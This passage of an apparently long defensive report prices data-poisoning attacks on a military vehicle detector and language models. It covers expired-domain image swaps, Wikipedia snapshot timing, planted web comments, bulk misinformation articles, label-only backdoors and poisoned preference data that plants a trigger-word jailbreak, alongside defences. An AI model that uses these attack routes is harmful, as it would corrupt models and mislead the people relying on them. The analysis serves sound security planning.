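Under the conjecture, the best defence tolerates more poisoned examples as the training set grows. In the language-model experiments, ordinary training failed at nearly the same number of poisoned examples however much clean data there was. The two are compatible because the conjecture limits only what the best defence could do, and ordinary training may do worse.

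Additional clean data can raise a vote's certified budget because the vote can include more models. Suppose the contractor's set grows from 100,000 images to 400,000 and each partition still holds 5,000. The number of models rises from 20 to 80, so the largest possible certified budget rises from 10 changes to 40. By contrast, a backdoor that requires 50 poisoned images to work against a single detector might still require only 50 after the expansion.

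Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier theoretical result that supports this reading: a defence can succeed in principle if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set. A near-constant number meets that condition, so ordinary training fails because of its method, not because the data make failure unavoidable.

### Whether the vehicle detector can afford it

The computing required is often a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Wang and Feizi trained models on 1.28 million small photographs and made each network narrower as the number of partitions grew. Training 16 such models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for a single full-sized model. Processing 50,000 images in large batches took 78 seconds with the 16 models, compared with 14 for the single model. But 16 partitions can certify at most eight changes. In Ghitu and Wicker's test with 500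 models, response time rose from 0.3 seconds to 150 on one graphics processor, though running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

For the hypothetical program, the rare class is the main constraint. With 250 partitions, each model would train on about eight rare-class images, close to the number per sign at which accuracy collapsed on GTSRB. With 20 partitions, each model would train on about 100, but even a unanimous vote would certify resistance to only ten insertions or deletions, which is equivalent to five altered images. To prove resistance to 25 altered images, the contractor would need at least 100 partitions, with about 20 rare-class images in each, and a unanimous vote.

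The office could get more from 20 partitions by making the annotator the unit. If the contractor assigns images to partitions by annotator, each annotator's work stays in one partition, and each partition contains the work of ten of the 200 annotators. Suppose the models vote 17 to 3 that a vehicle is present. Even if six dishonest annotators falsified all 3,000 of their images, they could change at most six votes, leaving a majority of 11 to 9.

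Grouping data by annotator requires a record of who labelled what that the annotators can't forge. The models may also be less accurate if each one learns the habits of only ten people. Wang and Feizi's related method, Temporal Aggregation, groups data by when it was collected, which limits the effect of attacks that start too late or don't last long enough.

A certificate is most practical when the task is easy relative to the amount of data, when only the labels might be poisoned, or when the system has time to run many models. For a detector that must recognize a rare vehicle in real time, the proven budget may be too small to be useful. The office could still use the vote as an extra defence and base the number in the requirement on poisoning tests.

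### What the proof leaves out

The calculation assumes that a poisoned example can affect only one model. Anything the models share can break that assumption. Levine and Feizi found a small case of this in code they had borrowed. The code adjusted image brightness using averages from the entire training set, even when a model was supposed to see only part of it. They fixed this by calculating the averages separately within each partition.

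The contractor's software could cause a similar problem when it rejects duplicate files. If an attacker inserts a copy of a clean image and the software discards the original, one insertion has also caused a deletion. The tester should count that as two changes, or make sure the software compares images only within the same partition.

A poisoned base model is far more serious. The contractor would probably train every partition's detector from the same base model, because 5,000 images are too few to train a good detector from scratch. If that model contains a backdoor, all 20 detectors may inherit it and miss the same vehicle. The vote would be unanimous, and the calculation would give the wrong answer the largest possible certified budget. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates have the same limit, since they cover only the data used to adapt the model.

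## Pricing the budget for scraped data

The vehicle detector's base model learned from 400 million images and captions scraped from the web. An attacker could try to poison that collection without access to the contractor, so the program office needs to know the cost of adding poisoned examples to it.

As before, an attacker who needs *k* poisoned items in the training set must plant *k* / *q* items, where *q* is the probability that a planted item is included. If access has a fixed cost *F* and each planted item costs *c*, the expected supply cost is *F* + *c* × (*k* / *q*).

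For scraped data, *q* is usually the hardest of these numbers to find. It depends on the route the planted items take, and anywhere from none to nearly all of them can reach the training set.

The formula gives an average, so the attacker in the earlier example, who planted 1,000 items to get 250 through, has almost an even chance of falling short. If each item survives or fails independently, planting about 1,100 gives a 95% chance of getting at least 250 through. In practice, many items may survive or fail together. If they all sit on one website or contain the same phrase, a single filtering rule could remove them all, and planting more wouldn't help.

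### Buying expired web domains

Many image collections are too large, or raise too many copyright problems, for their maintainers to distribute as files. Instead, the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the images can change between the list's publication and the download.

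People rent domains, such as example.com, and have to keep renewing them. When an owner lets one lapse, anyone can rent it and put different images at the old addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer saw one image and later users receive another. The attacker can't alter the captions, which are in the published list.

For ten data sets, the researchers counted the images on expired domains that a registrar was offering for sale. They then worked out how many of these images an attacker could control for a given sum by buying the domains with the most images per dollar first. They later added three newer data sets, and the table shows five of the 13. Its last column converts the share into a number of images.

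| Data set | Year | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000, at least | Number of images, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

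Carlini and colleagues conclude that older data sets are easier to poison because more of their domains have expired. That holds for an attack that needs a fixed fraction of the data. But a backdoor that needs a fixed number of images costs more to plant in the older data sets, since $1,000 buys about 190 images in the oldest and several hundred thousand in the largest.

The paper's best-known figure is that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 a year. That share is 40,800 images, so the average price is

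$60 / 40,800 ≈ $0.0015 per image.

The price rises as the best bargains run out. For $1,000, the average is about half a cent.

These prices differ between the two versions of the paper, so it helps to cite the version. The first version used Google Domains prices from August 2022, and its main table assumed a budget of $10,000. The second used prices from July 2023 and a budget of $1,000, but its list of domains for sale still dated from August 2022. The second version's text also kept a range of 0.02% to 0.79%, which matches the older $10,000 table. For LAION-400M, the tenfold larger budget bought only slightly more of the images, at least 0.06% compared with at least 0.05%, though the two figures use prices from different dates.

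The researchers bought six domains for each of the original data sets. According to Carlini's talk abstract, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, this gave them control over 0.01% of each data set. They poisoned nothing, returning error messages instead of images, and used the requests to count downloads. People were still downloading LAION-400M at least ten times a month. In six months, the researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads across all the data sets.

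The timing of the download largely determines *q* for this attack. A developer who downloads the images after the attacker has taken over the domain will receive the poisoned ones, but one who already has a copy will receive none, so *q* is zero however much the attacker spends. The program office should ask which list the base model's developer used and when they downloaded the images.

#### The test with 1,000 replaced images

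Carlini and colleagues tested whether such an attacker could do harm without controlling the captions. They replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M, then trained a model to match images with captions. Such a model can classify an image by choosing the label that fits it best.

In the first attack, the researchers chose ten labels, such as "apple", and an unrelated picture for each. For each label, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions contained it with copies of the chosen picture. The trained model gave the attacker's label to 60% of the ten pictures. The second attack targeted a safety filter for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The researchers paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions marked as unsafe in the data set's list, to make the filter wrongly flag the pictures. The reported success rate is above 90% in the paper's main text but 90% in its appendix,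 which would be nine of the ten.

For each target, the 1,000 images made up 0.00025% of the data. The researchers didn't try smaller numbers, so *k*\* could be well below 1,000. The success rates are imprecise because each attack had ten targets. If the targets are treated as independent, the 95% one-sided lower bound is 30% for six successes in ten and 61% for nine in ten. All 20 targets shared a single training run, so the experiment didn't measure variation between runs.

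The experiment did not measure how much of the poison would survive a developer's filters. The attack on each target used 1,000 copies of one picture, and a developer who removed duplicate images would probably discard most of them. An attacker could use varied pictures instead, but might need more. Because the attacks targeted particular photographs, the program office can't use 1,000 as the number of images needed for a backdoor triggered by a painted panel.

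#### The cost of suitable captions

The researchers needed 10,000 images with particular captions for the first attack, and they allowed up to $1,000 for the domains that held them. That limit is 10 cents an image, nearly 70 times the average price of $0.0015, at which 10,000 images would cost about $15. The actual cost could have been anywhere below the limit.

The researchers also chose labels that appeared at least 1,000 times in captions linked to cheap domains. An attacker who wants to affect one type of military vehicle can't switch to a more common label. Suppose 20,000 of the base model's 400 million captions name the rare vehicle. If 0.71% of those images are on expired domains, as in LAION-400M overall, only 142 are available. An attacker who needs 250 couldn't get them all from expired domains at any price.

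The true number could be much higher or lower, because pictures of one subject tend to cluster on the same websites. A single abandoned site for vehicle enthusiasts might hold thousands. If the developer still has the list of image addresses and captions, searching the captions for the vehicle's name and checking which domains have lapsed would be more informative than any average price.

#### The search for real attacks

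Carlini and colleagues also looked for evidence that someone had already done this. They searched for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the data set's release. Among CC3M domains with more than ten images, they found one. It belonged to a company that holds domains for resale, and it returned advertisements in place of the images. An exact comparison of the files identified two more candidates, but these domains had expired without changing owner.

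The search in LAION-400M found no attack, but it was less thorough. By August 2022, about 183 million of its images had changed in some way, too many to inspect, so the researchers sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes. An attacker who controlled a few hundred images could easily have escaped that sample.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. Developers usually train on snapshots rather than the live site, though, and a snapshot permanently keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. An attacker who could predict when an article would be copied would need a false edit to last only a short time, an attack Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

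"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates how many malicious edits would reach a snapshot of the English Wikipedia. An edit fails if it is made after the snapshot has captured the article, or if an editor removes it before then. The paper uses 18 months of edit records and the timing of earlier snapshots to calculate the chance that an edit avoids both failures. With the best timing, that chance averages 6.5% across all articles.

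The researchers describe this as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison. It also works as an inclusion probability for a single edit. To get 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot, an attacker would need

250 / 0.065 ≈ 3,850 edits.

Some assumptions make the estimate too low. The researchers used pessimistic bounds on when each article was copied, and they allowed only one attempt per article. Others make it too high. The calculation ignores limits on how fast an account can edit and the bans that would probably follow thousands of false edits in one day. The researchers also picked the best timing with hindsight, although they expect an attacker could come close by studying past snapshots. They made no edits themselves, so nobody has tested the figure directly.

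The estimate also leaves out any filtering a developer may do after the snapshot, which would lower *q* further. Smaller editions of Wikipedia may be more exposed, because their snapshots take less time and are easier to predict. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the editions were easier to poison than the English one.

### Posting comments on other people's pages

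Wikipedia makes up a small part of a language model's training text. Most of the rest comes from ordinary web pages, many of which let visitors post comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set.

They started with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. They replaced existing comments in the archived copies with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, then processed the pages with software used for Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. The table gives the share that passed each stage, and the last column is the product of the earlier stages' shares.

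| Stage | Share that passes | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The software keeps the comment when it extracts the text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the test for English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, getting 250 poisoned documents through, the number that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, would take

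250 / 0.0013 ≈ 192,000 pages.

The 0.13% figure assumes an attacker who picks pages at random from the crawl, including the 97% with no comment section. A real attacker can see whether a page takes comments. For pages that do, the inclusion probability is 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%, so the attacker needs about 6,300 pages. If posting a comment cost one cent (an invented figure), the attacker would pay $63 instead of $1,920. Someone who quotes the 0.13% without saying that it assumes random selection could therefore overstate the price thirtyfold.

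Both figures leave out two earlier steps. The site must accept the attacker's comment, and the crawler must visit the page while the comment is still there. The simulation skipped both steps because it replaced comments that sites had already accepted, on pages the crawler had already visited. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that sites may block automated posts in ways their method couldn't detect. If half the comments got past the sites' defences and the crawler returned in time for half of those, the inclusion probability would be about 1%, and the attacker would need about 25,000 pages.

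Some comment sections also require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, 84,429 (about 23%) accepted posts without one. Account requirements reduce the number of easy targets, but an attacker who needs several thousand pages would still have plenty.

#### Whether planted comments change a model

The 250-document figure may not apply to comments, which are much shorter than Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus.

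The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens. When 0.001% of them (520,000 tokens) were poisoned, the model preferred the attacker's company in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. At about 50 tokens per comment, that is roughly 10,000 comments. With a 4% chance of inclusion, the attacker would have to post on about 260,000 pages, about 40 times as many as the 250-document figure implies.

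Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers further trained the model on clean instruction-following examples. The poisoned model then favored the attacker's company 53.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the clean model. Larger models generally retained less of the effect. A developer who releases a model after this kind of training may therefore be harder to attack than the price of the comments suggests, at least when the attacker wants to shift an opinion.

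#### Why advertisements don't work

An attacker can also buy automated advertising to put text on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because the archive stores pages before the advertisements load. When they loaded 10,000 pages fully, they still found no advertiser-written text in the part a text scraper would collect. The inclusion probability is therefore close to zero, so poisoning this kind of data through advertising would be very expensive even if each advertisement is cheap.

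### The price of false articles

An attacker who wants a model to repeat a false claim can write whole articles. Alber and colleagues (2025) tested this with medical misinformation in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens increased harmful answers by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The models' scores on standard tests did not change.

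Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100 to generate. Poisoning 0.001% of the training tokens would take 20 million tokens, or 500 per article, and each article would cost less than a quarter of a cent.

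The quoted $100 covers only the writing. All 40,000 articles must reach the training set, so the attacker would need to publish more than that and pay for websites to host them. If 4% survived, as with the comments, the attacker would have to write a million articles, at a cost of about $2,500. No one has shown that the 4% applies to whole articles, but the calculation suggests that the full supply cost could be far higher than $100.

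The estimate also assumes that the amount of poison needed grows in proportion to the training data. That is reasonable for medical claims, which accurate articles contradict, but the amount probably scales with the text on the same subject rather than with all 2 trillion tokens. Only a few accurate pages may contradict a false claim about an obscure drug, whereas a great many contradict one about a common vaccine.

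#### The Pravda network

A possible real case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin articles in many languages. It has few human readers, and some researchers suspect that its operators want AI systems to absorb the material. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots with false claims the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time.

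Alyukov and colleagues found much less in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). In their test of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. The references mostly appeared in answers to narrow questions that better sources had published little about. The choice of questions probably explains part of the disagreement, since NewsGuard tested claims it already knew the network had promoted.

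Neither test can establish that anyone poisoned a model's training. Chatbots often search the web before answering, so one that cites a Pravda article may have found it seconds earlier. Searching doesn't change the model's parameters, so an answer found that way gives no information about *k* or *q*. A better test would turn off web search and compare models trained before and after the network began publishing. Until someone finds an effect that way, the network shows that an organization will pay to publish false articles in bulk, but not how many it takes to change a model.

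### Defences as price changes

A defence that lowers *q* raises the number of items an attacker must plant. Cutting *q* to a tenth multiplies the item costs by ten and leaves the fixed cost unchanged. When an item costs a fraction of a cent, a government could easily afford that increase. A defence is more valuable if it closes a route completely or forces the attacker to do something conspicuous, such as making thousands of edits in a day.

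#### Checking that images haven't changed

The standard protection against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. In practice, any change to the file changes the code. The maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the downloading software discards images that don't match. This reduces *q* to zero for images replaced after the maintainer calculated the hashes, but it doesn't protect against images that were already poisoned by then.

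Images with harmless changes also fail the hash check. Carlini and colleagues compared the 3.3 million images in CC3M with the originals from 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched exactly. Websites had often resized or recompressed the other 1.8 million. A developer who enforced the hashes would lose about two-thirds of the data set to block an attack that may need a few hundred images. Hashes that ignore small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that passes them.

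When the researchers revised their paper in 2024, six data sets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, had published hashes, and the researchers had added a hash-checking option to the most popular downloading tool. But three data sets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Two older collections of faces already had hashes, but most downloading programs ignored them. Because publishing hashes doesn't change the attacker's price unless they are checked, the program office should ask whether the base model's developer checked them during the download.

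#### Delaying the snapshot

Wikipedia could make frontrunning harder by holding each snapshot for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues found that editors make about half of all reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day. They conclude the delay would reduce vandalism in the snapshot by a factor of five.

The gain against a well-timed attack would probably be smaller. The researchers estimate that an attacker can place an edit within about an hour of the snapshot, and 32% of reversions take longer than that. Waiting a day would reduce the share of edits that survive from 32% to 10%, so the attacker would need about 12,000 edits instead of 3,850.

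Another option is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker can't predict when each one will be copied. With an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism, this would protect about 90% of articles if the attacker doesn't keep restoring the false text. The researchers shared both proposals with Wikipedia, and researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness. The 2024 version of the paper does not report that Wikipedia had adopted either.

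#### Filtering and rewriting text

Ordinary filters already increase the number of pages an attacker needs to plant comments on. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, but only 5.5% of those survived the filters, so an attacker needs about 18 times as many pages as without the filters. The filters were designed to remove poor-quality pages, not to find attacks, and pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

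An attacker can download the same filters and test comments against them before posting. The researchers had a language model revise each comment over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. The filters evaluate the whole page, so changing one short comment probably makes little difference. An attacker would gain more by choosing pages that already pass.

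Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues measured how often different kinds of poison survived this rewriting on pages that had already passed the filters. The last column of the table multiplies each survival rate by the 6,300 pages with comment sections calculated earlier.

| Poison | Survives rewriting | Pages needed for 250 documents, about |
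|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% | 9,700 |
| Trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% | 94,000 |
| Trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% | 530,000 |

Rewriting removes strange strings of characters and keeps fluent claims, so it is a good defence against the gibberish backdoor that the 250-document figure is based on but a poor one against propaganda. The researchers tested only one rewriting model, and a trigger made of ordinary words might survive more often.

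Developers could go further and strip out comments before training, which would bring *q* close to zero for this route but also remove the useful discussion on those pages. Graf and colleagues write that current software mostly judges whole documents and does not separate comments from the page's main text. The 4% estimate is a reasonable starting point for a developer who uses such software, and the office can lower it for any extra filtering the developer can document.

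## Pricing the budget for contractor-labelled data

To change the contractor's 100,000 labelled images, an attacker needs a person, or a stolen account, with permission to edit labels. Buying domains or posting comments won't work because the images aren't on public web pages. Once an annotator is bribed, extra labels cost almost nothing, so the attacker's budget depends on how many people must cheat and which labels each of them can change.

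### Who labels military images

Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyse drone video, used anonymous crowd workers to label images in its early days. The Intercept (2019) reported that in October 2017 Google, then a contractor on the program, sent satellite images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower (later Figure Eight), a company that paid people small fees to do small tasks online. A CrowdFlower account executive said the workers didn't know they were working for Google or the military. The company had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States, but The Intercept did not report where Maven's labellers lived.

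Hiding the client's name offers only a little protection. A worker who doesn't know who the client is has no obvious reason to sabotage the work, but a foreign intelligence service that recognised the images could have its own people sign up as labellers.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven in 2022, now buys labelling under much tighter conditions. NGA (2024) invited bids for Sequoia, a single contract worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years, and called it the agency's largest labelling effort to date. According to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025), the agency chose the startup Enabled Intelligence in September 2025 for a three-year base period with a four-year option.

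Enabled Intelligence recruits annotators with high-level security clearances, under the job title *TS-SCI Cleared Data Annotator*. Technical.ly reports that the company's employees must work in person because the work is sensitive. The company also hires through Melwood, a non-profit employer of people with disabilities. Melwood (2024) announced a plan to recruit and train 100 annotators for the company.

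Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* lists BAE Systems, Vantor and Whiteboard Federal among the partners on the contract. Each partner or subcontractor that handles labels may bring its own staff, managers and software, so a program office that vets only the main contractor's annotators could miss others with the same access.

### Access without evidence of poisoning

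Labelling companies have had security lapses, but the known cases involve exposed documents rather than false labels. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, which labels data for Google, Meta and xAI, had managed projects in public Google Docs. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes 85 documents of instructions, training data and other project material that anyone with the link could open. Outsiders could also edit some of them. GuruFocus' *Scale AI Faces Security Concerns Over Use of Public Google Docs* (2025) reported no evidence of a breach and said the company had since blocked public sharing.

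In September 2025, Scale AI sued a competitor, Mercor, and a former Scale department head. According to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025), the lawsuit alleges that the former employee copied more than 100 documents to a personal account while in contact with Mercor. If the allegation is true, a trusted insider misused ordinary access for commercial gain. Neither case involved a claim that anyone had altered training data, and the named clients were commercial.

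### Backdoors planted with labels alone

Annotators usually can't alter the images they label. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes attacks that change only labels, starting with work from 2011, and notes that they leave no strange-looking images for the victim to spot. Researchers generally believed that an attacker who could change only labels could make a model less accurate but couldn't plant a backdoor, because the trigger would never appear in the training images.

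Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed how to plant one anyway. Their method, FLIP, has three steps.

1. Train a model on conventionally poisoned data, with the trigger added to some images and their labels changed. Save the parameters as training proceeds.
2. Search for labels on the clean images that would move the parameters in nearly the same way.
3. Flip the labels for which the search most strongly favours a wrong class.

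For the second step, let *θ*₀ be the parameters at some point in training. One update on the poisoned images changes them to *θ*ₚ, and one update on the clean images with false labels changes them to *θ*ₗ. The search minimizes

‖*θ*ₚ − *θ*ₗ‖² / ‖*θ*ₚ − *θ*₀‖².

A value of zero would mean that the false labels had exactly the same effect as the images with the trigger.

Jha and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, with trucks as the class to misclassify. The table gives the share of truck pictures containing the trigger to which the model gave the attacker's chosen label, averaged over ten runs.

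| Labels flipped | Share of all labels | Faint wave across the image | Patches in four corners | Three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

For a success threshold of 90%, *k*\* is between 150 and 300 with the corner patches, between 500 and 1,000 with the wave, and above 1,500 with the altered pixels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reproduced the wave result almost exactly. But in its test with a patch in only one corner, 1,500 flips succeeded 32.4% of the time.

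Stating the budget as a share of all labels makes this attack look easier than it would be for a group of annotators. In the experiment with the wave pattern, Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flipped labels were on pictures of trucks. The dataset has 5,000 truck pictures, so the attacker changed 3% of all labels but 26% of the labels in one class. If a contractor assigned images to 200 annotators at random, an attacker would need about 52 of them to control that many truck labels. Even those 52 wouldn't be assigned the particular pictures that FLIP selects, and choosing truck pictures at random took roughly ten times as many flips.

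The attack also works, though sometimes less well, when the attacker has to guess which network the victim will use. Labels designed for one network gave 98% success on a larger related network, but only 40% when the victim retrained just the last layer of a large pretrained model. The second case is closer to how the vehicle detector's contractor works.

A simpler attack may suit object detectors better. Jha and colleagues describe earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which the trigger is a combination of objects already in the image. For example, a dishonest annotator could leave rare-class vehicles unmarked whenever they appear beside a fuel truck. This attack requires no optimization and no access to the pixels, but the attacker must later arrange for a fuel truck to be beside the vehicle.

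### Poisoned preference data

Sequoia also covers systems that process language, and language models learn from another kind of label. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

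In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr studied an annotator who writes harmful requests ending in a secret word and always marks the more harmful answer as better. They simulated this in a public data set of about 42,500 comparisons. With 212 poisoned comparisons (0.5%), the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Corrupting the finished language model required poisoning around 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100.

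If 200 annotators had shared those comparisons equally, each would have handled about 213. One dishonest annotator could therefore have corrupted the reward model, but corrupting the finished model would have taken about ten. The researchers partly attribute the difference to the second stage of training, in which the language model writes its own answers and the annotator can no longer label them. The attack needed fewer poisoned comparisons when it covered a single topic, such as murder, or when training went over the data more times.

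The attacker in that study wrote the prompts too. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few choices an annotator must flip without touching the prompts or answers. Suppose a reward model computes its score from *n* fixed features of each answer. For comparison *i*, let *d*ᵢ be the difference between the two answers' features, and let *w*ᵢ be 1 or −1 depending on which answer the annotator preferred. The labels then affect the trained reward model only through the sum

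*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ,

taken over all *N* comparisons, so the last term is *w*_N_ *d*_N_.

That sum has only *n* components, one for each feature, so when there are many more comparisons than features, many different sets of labels produce the same reward model. The attacker can search for the set with the fewest flips.

Kusaka and colleagues started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. On a data set of 160,800 comparisons, their search removed 20% to 30% of the flips, and on a set of 73,907, it removed 8% to 13%. Removing flips could also weaken the attack. For one model trained on the larger set, the answers became 27% longer instead of 55%. In their mathematics, they assume that the attacker knows the features and that training doesn't change them.

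Other results don't give a single fraction to plan around. *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks that worked with 0.5% poisoned comparisons or 0.3% flipped labels. But *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need many of them. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), an annotator who can only flip labels has less freedom than an attacker who can add comparisons, because the comparisons already exist.

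### How many annotators the attack needs

In the hypothetical test of the vehicle detector, 50 poisoned images of the rare class were enough for the attack to succeed. That attacker could alter both images and annotations, so the program office would have to repeat the test for an attacker who controls only labels. For illustration, this calculation assumes that 50 wrong labels among the 2,000 rare-class images would also be enough.

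It assumes that software assigns images at random and gives all 200 annotators equal workloads. It also assumes that the dishonest annotators work together and falsify every rare-class label they can, while the honest ones make no mistakes.

With one label per image, each annotator handles about ten rare-class images, so the attacker needs five annotators, or 2.5% of the workforce.

Suppose the contractor instead collects three labels per image and keeps the majority answer. If a share *m* of the labels is malicious, the result is wrong when two or three of an image's labels are malicious. The chance of that is

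3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³ = 3*m*² − 2*m*³.

Setting this equal to 2.5% gives *m* = 9.4%, or 19 annotators. The formula treats the three labels as independent draws, which would allow one person to label the same image twice. If three different people label each image, 19 dishonest annotators produce an average of 48.6 wrong results and 20 produce 53.8, so the attacker needs 20.

These are averages, so five annotators have only about an even chance of receiving 50 rare-class images between them. For a 95% chance of success, the attacker needs about seven annotators with single labelling and 22 with triple labelling.

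Triple labelling helps most against small attacks, because when few annotators are dishonest, two of them rarely get the same image. The table shows how many dishonest annotators are needed, on average, to produce each number of wrong labels.

| Wrong labels needed among 2,000 | One label per image | Three labels per image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50 | 5 | 20 |
| 200 | 20 | 40 |

The contractor gets more protection if a trustworthy reviewer also examines every rare-class image on which the three annotators differ. The attacker then succeeds only when all three are dishonest, which requires about 60 dishonest annotators. Honest mistakes would add to the reviewer's work. If each annotator errs on 5% of the images, they will disagree on about 285 of the 2,000.

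### One person with enough permission

The reviewer in that arrangement can change the final label, so an attacker who bribes the reviewer may not need to bribe any annotators. The same is true of an administrator who can edit the label database or an engineer who maintains the vote-counting software. Any of them could alter 50 labels alone, whether the contractor collected one label per image or three.

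Someone who can edit the labelling instructions may have even wider influence. Suppose an outsider adds a line telling annotators to treat vehicles with a certain panel as decoys and leave them unmarked. All three annotators would honestly follow it, so the reviewer would see no disagreement. Nobody has reported such an attack, but the editable documents at Scale AI included project instructions, so the program office should ask who can edit the contractor's instructions.

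The attacker will choose the cheapest route. Suppose, with invented prices, that an annotator costs $10,000 to bribe and an administrator $100,000. With single labelling, bribing five annotators costs $50,000. Triple labelling raises the cost of bribing annotators to $200,000, but the attacker can bribe the administrator instead, so the supply cost only doubles to $100,000. The contractor would get no further benefit from a fourth or fifth label until it restricted what the administrator could do.

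### How controls change the number

The table gives the number of people needed to produce 50 wrong labels under different arrangements. Its last two rows assume that administrators can still change labels, while the others assume they can't.

| Arrangement | One label per image | Three labels per image |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators choose their own images | 1 | 2 |
| Random assignment, 200 annotators | 5 | 20 |
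| Random assignment, 100 annotators | 3 | 10 |
| One administrator can overwrite labels | 1 | 1 |
| Two administrators must approve each change | 2 | 2 |

#### Random assignment

An annotator who can browse the images could pick out 50 from the rare class. With triple labelling, two annotators who chose the same 50 could outvote the third on every one. Assigning images at random prevents both, and it makes attacks like FLIP harder because the attacker can't choose which labels to flip. Random assignment works only if annotators can't trade tasks or skip images until they get the ones they want.

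#### Hidden check items

A contractor can mix in images whose correct labels it already knows and see who gets them wrong. Suppose a share *g* of the rare-class images an annotator sees are checks, and the contractor discards all the work of anyone who fails one. An annotator who falsifies *f* labels escapes with probability (1 − *g*)^*f*, so on average the attacker gets

*f* × (1 − *g*)^*f*

false labels from each annotator. With 5% checks, falsifying all ten gives an average of 6.0, and the attacker needs nine annotators instead of five. With 20% checks, the best choice is to falsify only four or five, which gives an average of 1.6 and raises the number to 31.

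Honest annotators also fail checks, so a real contractor would have to tolerate some failures, and the attacker would need fewer people than this. The checks must also resemble the attacker's targets. An annotator who falsifies labels only on rare-class vehicles will pass every check that shows an ordinary car, and one who falsifies labels only on vehicles with a panel will pass most rare-class checks as well. Colluding annotators may also recognise checks that the contractor reuses.

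#### Software audits

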